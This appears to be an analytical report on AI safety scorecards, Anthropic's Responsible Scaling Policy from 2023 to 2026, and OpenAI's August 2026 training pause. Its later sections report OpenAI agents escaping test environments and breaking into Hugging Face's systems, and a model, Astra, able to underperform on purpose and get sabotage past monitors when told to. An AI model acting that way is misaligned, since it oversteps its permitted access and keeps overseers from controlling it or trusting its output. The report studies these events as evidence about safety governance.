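The institute says published safety frameworks have "weak teeth". They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, and the reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

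The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, which argued publicly and at length for its change, now makes a pause depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safety requirements if rivals behave less cautiously. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

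Anthropic still received a B− for its framework, the best grade in that area, and its overall grade was C+, as in the previous edition. The panel was also grading the rest of the document, and Anthropic's definitions and threat models are more detailed than other companies'. But a reader who looked only at the grades would not have noticed that the leading company had given up one of its most demanding promises.

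In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. Mistral lets customers download its models' weights, so customers choose the safety controls for their own uses, and anyone can examine the models. The company also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

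The objection has some force. One indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once customers have the weights. Wang and colleagues' scorecard has a similar problem, since it gave Meta zero for protecting weights when the public could download Meta's main model. Access to the weights also lets researchers test a model directly, which can be more useful than reading a company's description of its tests. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the survey without closing its models, and it did neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and the reviewers graded them higher than Mistral on existing harms.

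### What a score can and cannot show

Companies that do well on one scorecard tend to do well on the others, although the level of the scores varies enormously.

| Company | White House pledges | SaferAI's framework score, 2026 revision | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
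| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the scorecards overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators and evidence for safety frameworks from SaferAI, though its own reviewers chose the grades. Lower in the rankings, the order can depend on what a scorecard measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

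Most zeros mean the researchers found no public proof. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that says nothing about its models' limitations or safety tests has broken that commitment, but it could have an excellent programme for detecting disloyal staff without disclosing it. The original commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Wang and colleagues instead scored each company's main model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small model that the commitments probably did not cover.

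A score can also be too high, because a company can publish something without doing it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had written its Preparedness Framework, so they counted a document about safety as evidence that it had kept a different promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory, so a company could raise its score without stopping anything harmful.

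Scorecards can also miss late publication. xAI published the missing model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, the month after the model's release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A yes-or-no score taken at the end of the year would treat xAI and Google as if they had published on launch day. They may have finished their tests before launch and been slow to write them up, but early users had to decide whether to trust the models without seeing the results.

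A company can publish a document on time and still leave out the useful information. Amazon and Apple described how they try to provoke bad behaviour from their models before release, but neither reported the results in the documents that Wang and colleagues examined.

The raters have views and connections that could influence their grades. As Axios points out, the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the institute's indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline both and still build safe products. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the G42 framework, which it ranked third. A published reason for each score is therefore more valuable than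 an average of confidential grades, although these views and connections don't make the grades wrong.

A company can therefore score highly even if its compliance is performative. The invented hiring company would earn every point for disclosure if it reported the gap its bias test had found and launched the software anyway. If customers started to choose suppliers by their scores, the company would have a reason to spend more on documents, which the raters can see, but no new reason to fix the software. Stelling and colleagues recognise the risk that public ratings could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

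Low scores are more informative in some cases. If a framework doesn't say who can stop a release, outsiders can't hold the company to a procedure, whatever its staff do in private. If an agent has no published safety tests, customers have no basis for trusting it except the developer's reputation.

### Whether higher scores go with safer systems

The most useful check would compare companies' scores with the measured safety of their models, or with the harm those models cause. Stelling and colleagues leave the link between commitments and practice to future research. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison, because the panel graded safety frameworks separately from current harms. The current harms grade draws on safety benchmarks (standard tests of how models behave), privacy, watermarking, military use and reported incidents.

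| Company | Published framework | Grade for framework | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Converting the letter grades to numbers on the institute's scale gives a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. That is fairly strong, but there are only nine companies, and reviewers who admired a company's framework may have graded its products more generously. A careful company would also tend to write a better framework and build a safer model, even if the framework had no effect on the model.

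There are exceptions. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but got better grades on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one. The Future of Life Institute attributes much of the Chinese companies' standing on safety frameworks to China's regulations. Perhaps binding rules also made their products safer, but we can't tell from the grades.

Benchmarks also miss a lot. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's models scored well on them while the company faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. One reviewer called passing the benchmarks "basic functionality".

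A fair comparison of incident records would have to allow for the number of users and how hard people had looked for problems. Popular products attract more attackers and more researchers, and a company that is open about its failures will appear to have more of them. Staufer and colleagues list eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, including both Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which had information in just one.

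Scorecards could still make systems safer by embarrassing companies into changing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it, though he has an obvious interest in thinking it works. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lauren Kogen of an older index, which rated technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed companies and campaigners, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information to use. This is evidence that the index helped campaigners, who may then put pressure on companies.

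This kind of pressure has not been enough to stop companies from weakening their most demanding promises. By the time the institute published its fourth edition, in Summer 2026, the four top-ranked companies had all weakened their pause pledges. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one.

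## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic came first or second on all three scorecards, but those mostly graded what companies disclose. The history of its Responsible Scaling Policy offers more direct evidence on whether a framework changes what a company does. The policy became the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Anthropic has published its own assessment of where the policy succeeded and failed, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has described in detail how the policy affected people's work.

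### An if-then promise

The original policy required stricter safeguards as models gained dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone create a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to strengthen protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and more capable models would need ASL-3. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

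The scheme's force came from Anthropic's pledge to pause if it failed to build adequate safeguards in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it listed four ways it had hoped the policy would reduce risk and judged how each had turned out. One was by acting as a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone or neglect.

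| Hoped-for effect | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forcing function: staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model | Worked. The company built better filters and met the ASL-3 standard |
| Race to the top: other developers adopt similar policies, and laws follow | Worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU now require such documents |
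| Consensus: a model crossing a threshold persuades others that the danger is real | Mostly failed. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed |
| Government help with safeguards too difficult for one company | Mostly failed. Governments moved slowly and put competitiveness first |

The race to the top is easy to confirm, but it shows only that companies and legislators copied a type of document. The forcing-function claim matters more here because it concerns what Anthropic's staff did.

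In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its public log of the policy that it had fallen short of the letter of the rules four times in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. Reporting a three-day delay suggests that staff took the text seriously and did not treat it merely as publicity. But Anthropic changed its practice in response to only one of the four lapses. It dealt with the other three by changing or clarifying the policy, including a move from testing every three months to every six.

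### The filters against chemical and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest models was low. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and the main model's answers and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wanted the classifiers to withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

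Karnofsky explains why this took more than good research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, and adjust the products each time the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some did not think the danger was serious.

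According to Karnofsky, the policy got departments to cooperate by making jailbreak resistance a public goal that the company's leaders supported. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, met the departments regularly and had a say in decisions that might weaken the filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without the policy or something very like it. He also thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

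He describes a smaller but perhaps more convincing effect. Anthropic wrote a report in May 2025 explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. The ethics staff whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed mostly had nothing like this to appeal to.

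All of this comes from an insider with a stake in the policy. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and has worked full-time on Anthropic's policy since January 2025, so he would probably praise it whether or not it had worked. He doesn't measure how the filters would have performed without the policy. Anthropic also had other reasons to build them, since no company wants its product used in a biological attack. Some competitors have installed similar filters, but those companies can't serve as a comparison group if they have frameworks of their own.

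Still, he describes a specific mechanism that colleagues could contradict, and he says he is unsure whether the filters deserved so much of the company's effort. His account makes it likely that the policy changed how much work went into the filters and how well staff coordinated it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have released its models without comparable protection.

### Security, and what the standard left out

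Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the weights, and he thinks the policy made Anthropic expand its security work faster. Much of the effort went into a few prominent measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make it hard to copy out a file as large as a model's weights unnoticed. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

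If he is right, the policy led to real work, but on too narrow a target. This resembles the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. Anthropic's later choices support his view. Its current plans include a long list of security improvements across the company, and in May 2026 it postponed part of a more ambitious security project to make faster progress on that list.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it covered theft by Anthropic's own technical experts, including those with permission to use the weights. Karnofsky considers preventing such theft an unrealistic goal for the time available. Version 2.2 settled the matter on 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

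One sign of performative compliance is a standard that becomes easier just before a company has to meet it. Anthropic did publish a reason for the change, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might get unfiltered access to a model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible for biological weapons, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

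### Eleven months without filters

The most serious evidence about the filters came out in August 2026, when Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

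A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, and also the logging, so nobody reviewed the flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic's rules allowed weaker filters for trusted users but called for access controls and monitoring. Anthropic seems to have failed to meet even that lower standard.

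To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

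The filters may still have worked for ordinary customers, who were the main subject of Karnofsky's claim. But the episode shows that an organisation can work hard to follow a rule, publish a report explaining how it complied, and still leave a large group of users outside the rule for almost a year. Insincerity seems an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from the gap and reported it voluntarily. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap by reading the policy or the May 2025 report.

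### Thresholds that nobody could settle

Anthropic had expected its models to cross capability thresholds clearly enough that it could show governments and competitors that AI had become dangerous. Instead, its models spent a long time near the threshold. By early 2026 they passed most of the company's quick biology tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can pass such tests without being able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because newer models overtake the ones in a trial before it ends.

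Anthropic made the cautious choice and activated ASL-3 despite this uncertainty. A company can add filters when it only suspects a risk, but it can't easily persuade a competitor or a legislature to act on that suspicion.

The threshold for automated AI research was no clearer. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later in version 3.0.

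Karnofsky writes that, under this kind of uncertainty, he felt great pressure to find that models lacked the abilities that defined the higher thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. For those thresholds, the old policy seemed to require security that could withstand attacks by governments. He saw no way for Anthropic to achieve this in the next couple of years without halting development or coming close to it, so declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have done the company enormous damage.

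Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. That is hard to check, since the same pressure would make an unreasonable decision look reasonable to the people involved. His admission that the pressure existed is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but it also supports the policy rewrite he had spent a year promoting.

Preparing for ASL-4 went badly for a related reason. The goals were so distant that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

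This fits the rest of his account, in which the achievable goal of resisting jailbreaks produced the most useful work. But the pledge to pause was meant for situations in which the necessary safeguards were not achievable, and a policy that requires only what a company can achieve will never require it to pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, compared it with the earlier text. These are the main differences they found:

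| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | Anthropic removed this language |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels beyond current models | Specified for the next level only |
| Security against theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended to the whole industry |
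| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |
| Plans | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals |

Anthropic reduced what it promised to do later, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did.

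The old policy was never entirely unconditional. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors also strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

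Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large research team. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither would apply if several developers were close in capability and some of them were careless.

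### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main defence is that a unilateral pause would not make the world safer. If a careful company stops and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects officials would dismiss the company as alarmist because the evidence of danger would probably still be unclear.

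He also argues that rigid promises about an unpredictable technology tend to be bad. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, which is close to what critics mean by performative compliance. He says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of these policies, and that he always regarded the first version as a draft.

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the policy differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), collected Anthropic staff's earlier descriptions of it. The first version said the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. When a sceptic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the document.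 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had consistently said in private that he saw it as a weaker commitment.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports version 3.0, largely conceded the point, writing that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more solid than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". The company benefited from that impression. Thomas agreed that the policy helped recruit people who cared about safety, though less than earlier talk of not advancing the state of the art.

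The exceptions in the old text, which Anthropic's defenders can cite, cover only part of the change. Mowshowitz notes that the second version's exception applied when another developer had reached a threshold first and Anthropic's models would add little to the danger. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold.

Mowshowitz and Habryka object that people made decisions about careers, and about how much to trust Anthropic, based on a promise that turned out to be a statement of intent. They think the company should lose trust as a result, and accepting Karnofsky's case for the new policy does not answer this objection. Neither wanted Anthropic to honour the old pledge for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change openly, before it had to choose between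 pausing and breaking its rule.

Critics also say that Anthropic dropped the pledge just as it began to constrain the company. The timing weakens this criticism only slightly. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so no single test result can have prompted it. But Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky wanted to act early because abandoning the pledge at the last moment would look worse. Both sides' accounts therefore largely support the conclusion that Anthropic gave up the pledge before it required a pause because the company expected that it eventually would and did not intend to comply.

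This leaves the pledge untested. It may have pushed staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards quickly, since missing the standard could have stopped a launch. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came instead from the prospect of public embarrassment and annoyed managers. If so, the Roadmap might motivate people nearly as well. Mowshowitz expects it to be much weaker, because a company faces few consequences for missing an aspiration.

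Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one it would abandon under pressure. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing very capable models. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found similar retreats at three of them.

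According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described version 3.0 as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dialling back its safety commitments, and TIME said it was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that it was a U-turn. The coverage shows that journalists, too, had understood the policy as a promise, but it provides no new evidence about how the policy worked inside the company.

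### What the new policy has delivered

Risk Reports have been the most useful part of the new policy so far. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just within the six-month limit. The second report disclosed the gap in the filters and corrected the first, which had rated the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low". The company now thinks "low" would have been right. The second report also described a separate incident in which a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, for about two weeks without biological filters.

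Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more honest about risk if honesty doesn't force it to stop, though Anthropic might have disclosed the same failures under the old policy.

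METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though the conclusion could still be correct. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, but it did not do so for the August report. Anthropic has since agreed to give embedded METR staff much deeper access.

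The company also had a Claude model review the August report against internal messages and documents. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them, for lack of time.

Anthropic has continued to change its thresholds. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. The revision also broadened the threshold in one respect. It now includes weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19,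 while the older wording referred to damage far beyond that.

This fits poorly with Karnofsky's explanation of why thresholds come under pressure, because crossing this one would not have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to extend its existing protections to more topics and send recommendations to policymakers. Either the company had a good technical reason for the change, as it says, or even modest consequences are enough to make a threshold inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses if they consider the crossing harmless, and to act cautiously about obvious dangers whatever their policies say.

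The Roadmap has a better record than a sceptic might have predicted. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can compare each goal with the result.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original deadline | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April. Anthropic moved a later deadline from May to September and reported that it had broadly met it |
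| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new goal to follow it |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in its reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic gave an automated system the same eight biological-weapons questions it had set for outsiders, and tested it against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took a day or two to do what had taken people weeks or months. This should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, although the comparison doesn't show how many remain.

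The retired goal is more doubtful. Anthropic had planned to test its methods thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models, but Anthropic (2026) admits in the Roadmap that it did less of this than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. That may be a sensible use of staff time. But the company had said it would try not to lower its goals merely because it couldn't carry them out, and it withdrew this one 18 days after the deadline. Since Anthropic sets the goals and grades the results, outsiders have little basis for deciding whether it dropped this goal because the work wasn't worth the staff time or because it couldn't carry it out.

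No version of the policy is known to have made Anthropic pause. The August report disclosed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than the company's best public model at the time. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 but still uses it internally, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepts a long and costly pause.

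Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. By late August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked whether Anthropic, which had reported security incidents of its own, would do the same.

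## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the pause of August 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before any model tested it. OpenAI still had a similar rule in August 2026, when one of its models seemed to trigger it and the company paused some of its most important training. No other case comes as close to showing that a frontier safety framework can make a developer slow down. However, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers a few weeks earlier, and that alone might have led OpenAI to pause.

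### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, deals only with severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, and these are the ones for cybersecurity:

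| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes an existing danger significantly worse | The model creates a new kind of danger with no precedent |
| In cybersecurity | It can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
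| During development | Controls against theft, and safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

Critical models need safeguards during development because they could do great damage even if OpenAI never sells them. During training and testing, developers give models tools, code to run and sometimes a network connection. A model that can break into hardened systems might break out of its test environment, attack outsiders, or disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to notice other dangers.

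The 2025 text did not specify the Critical safeguards. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

### Who decides, and what a careless rival can change

A committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

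OpenAI's framework is clearer than most about who makes the final decision, which Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the frameworks they studied. But the person who decides also runs the business, and the members of the advisory group owe their positions to that person. The board committee is the only real check, and it depends on information from the people it oversees. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, which might make it awkward for leadership to overrule the group quietly.

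Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

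A reasonable argument for this clause is that strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. The argument is much weaker for accidents during development, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run a model that might escape its test environment. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also requires little of OpenAI if the rival has no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August posts about Astra.

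### From the Hugging Face breach to Astra's release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, counted this among at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all while safeguards were deliberately lowered. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

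On 7 August OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

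On 18 August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This type of training rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. The largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

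OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after that post, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

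OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Only businesses could use it at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers had wider access, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more cybersecurity defenders. Automated monitors could stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

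OpenAI's tests suggest the delay produced, or at least coincided with, a safer model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, with security systems as bait. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

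A worse result, disclosed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitoring was one of the three safeguards OpenAI had named in August, along with better-behaved models and tighter security. The company released Astra anyway, pointing out that it was less likely than Sol to break security rules when nobody told it to. That judgement may be sound, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework's test, which is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

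### How much of the pause the framework explains

OpenAI published its Critical threshold at least 16 months before it suspected that Astra had reached it, and used the same definition in August 2026 as in April 2025. It could have loosened the definition as Astra approached the threshold, much as Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI also acted the day after staff decided they couldn't rule out Critical, without waiting for proof. These facts support the view that the framework was a cause of the pause.

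But the threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI cited both the threshold and the breach on 18 August, but on 1 September it dated the pause from the breach. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, says OpenAI halted development in July. If so, the pause began before OpenAI had the test results that raised the alarm about Astra. In the system card, OpenAI also separates the controls it added after the breach from those it added soon afterwards because of the possible Critical finding. Together, these accounts suggest the following division:

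| What OpenAI did | When | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the breach, reportedly from July | Mainly the breach |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | 7 August | The Critical threshold |
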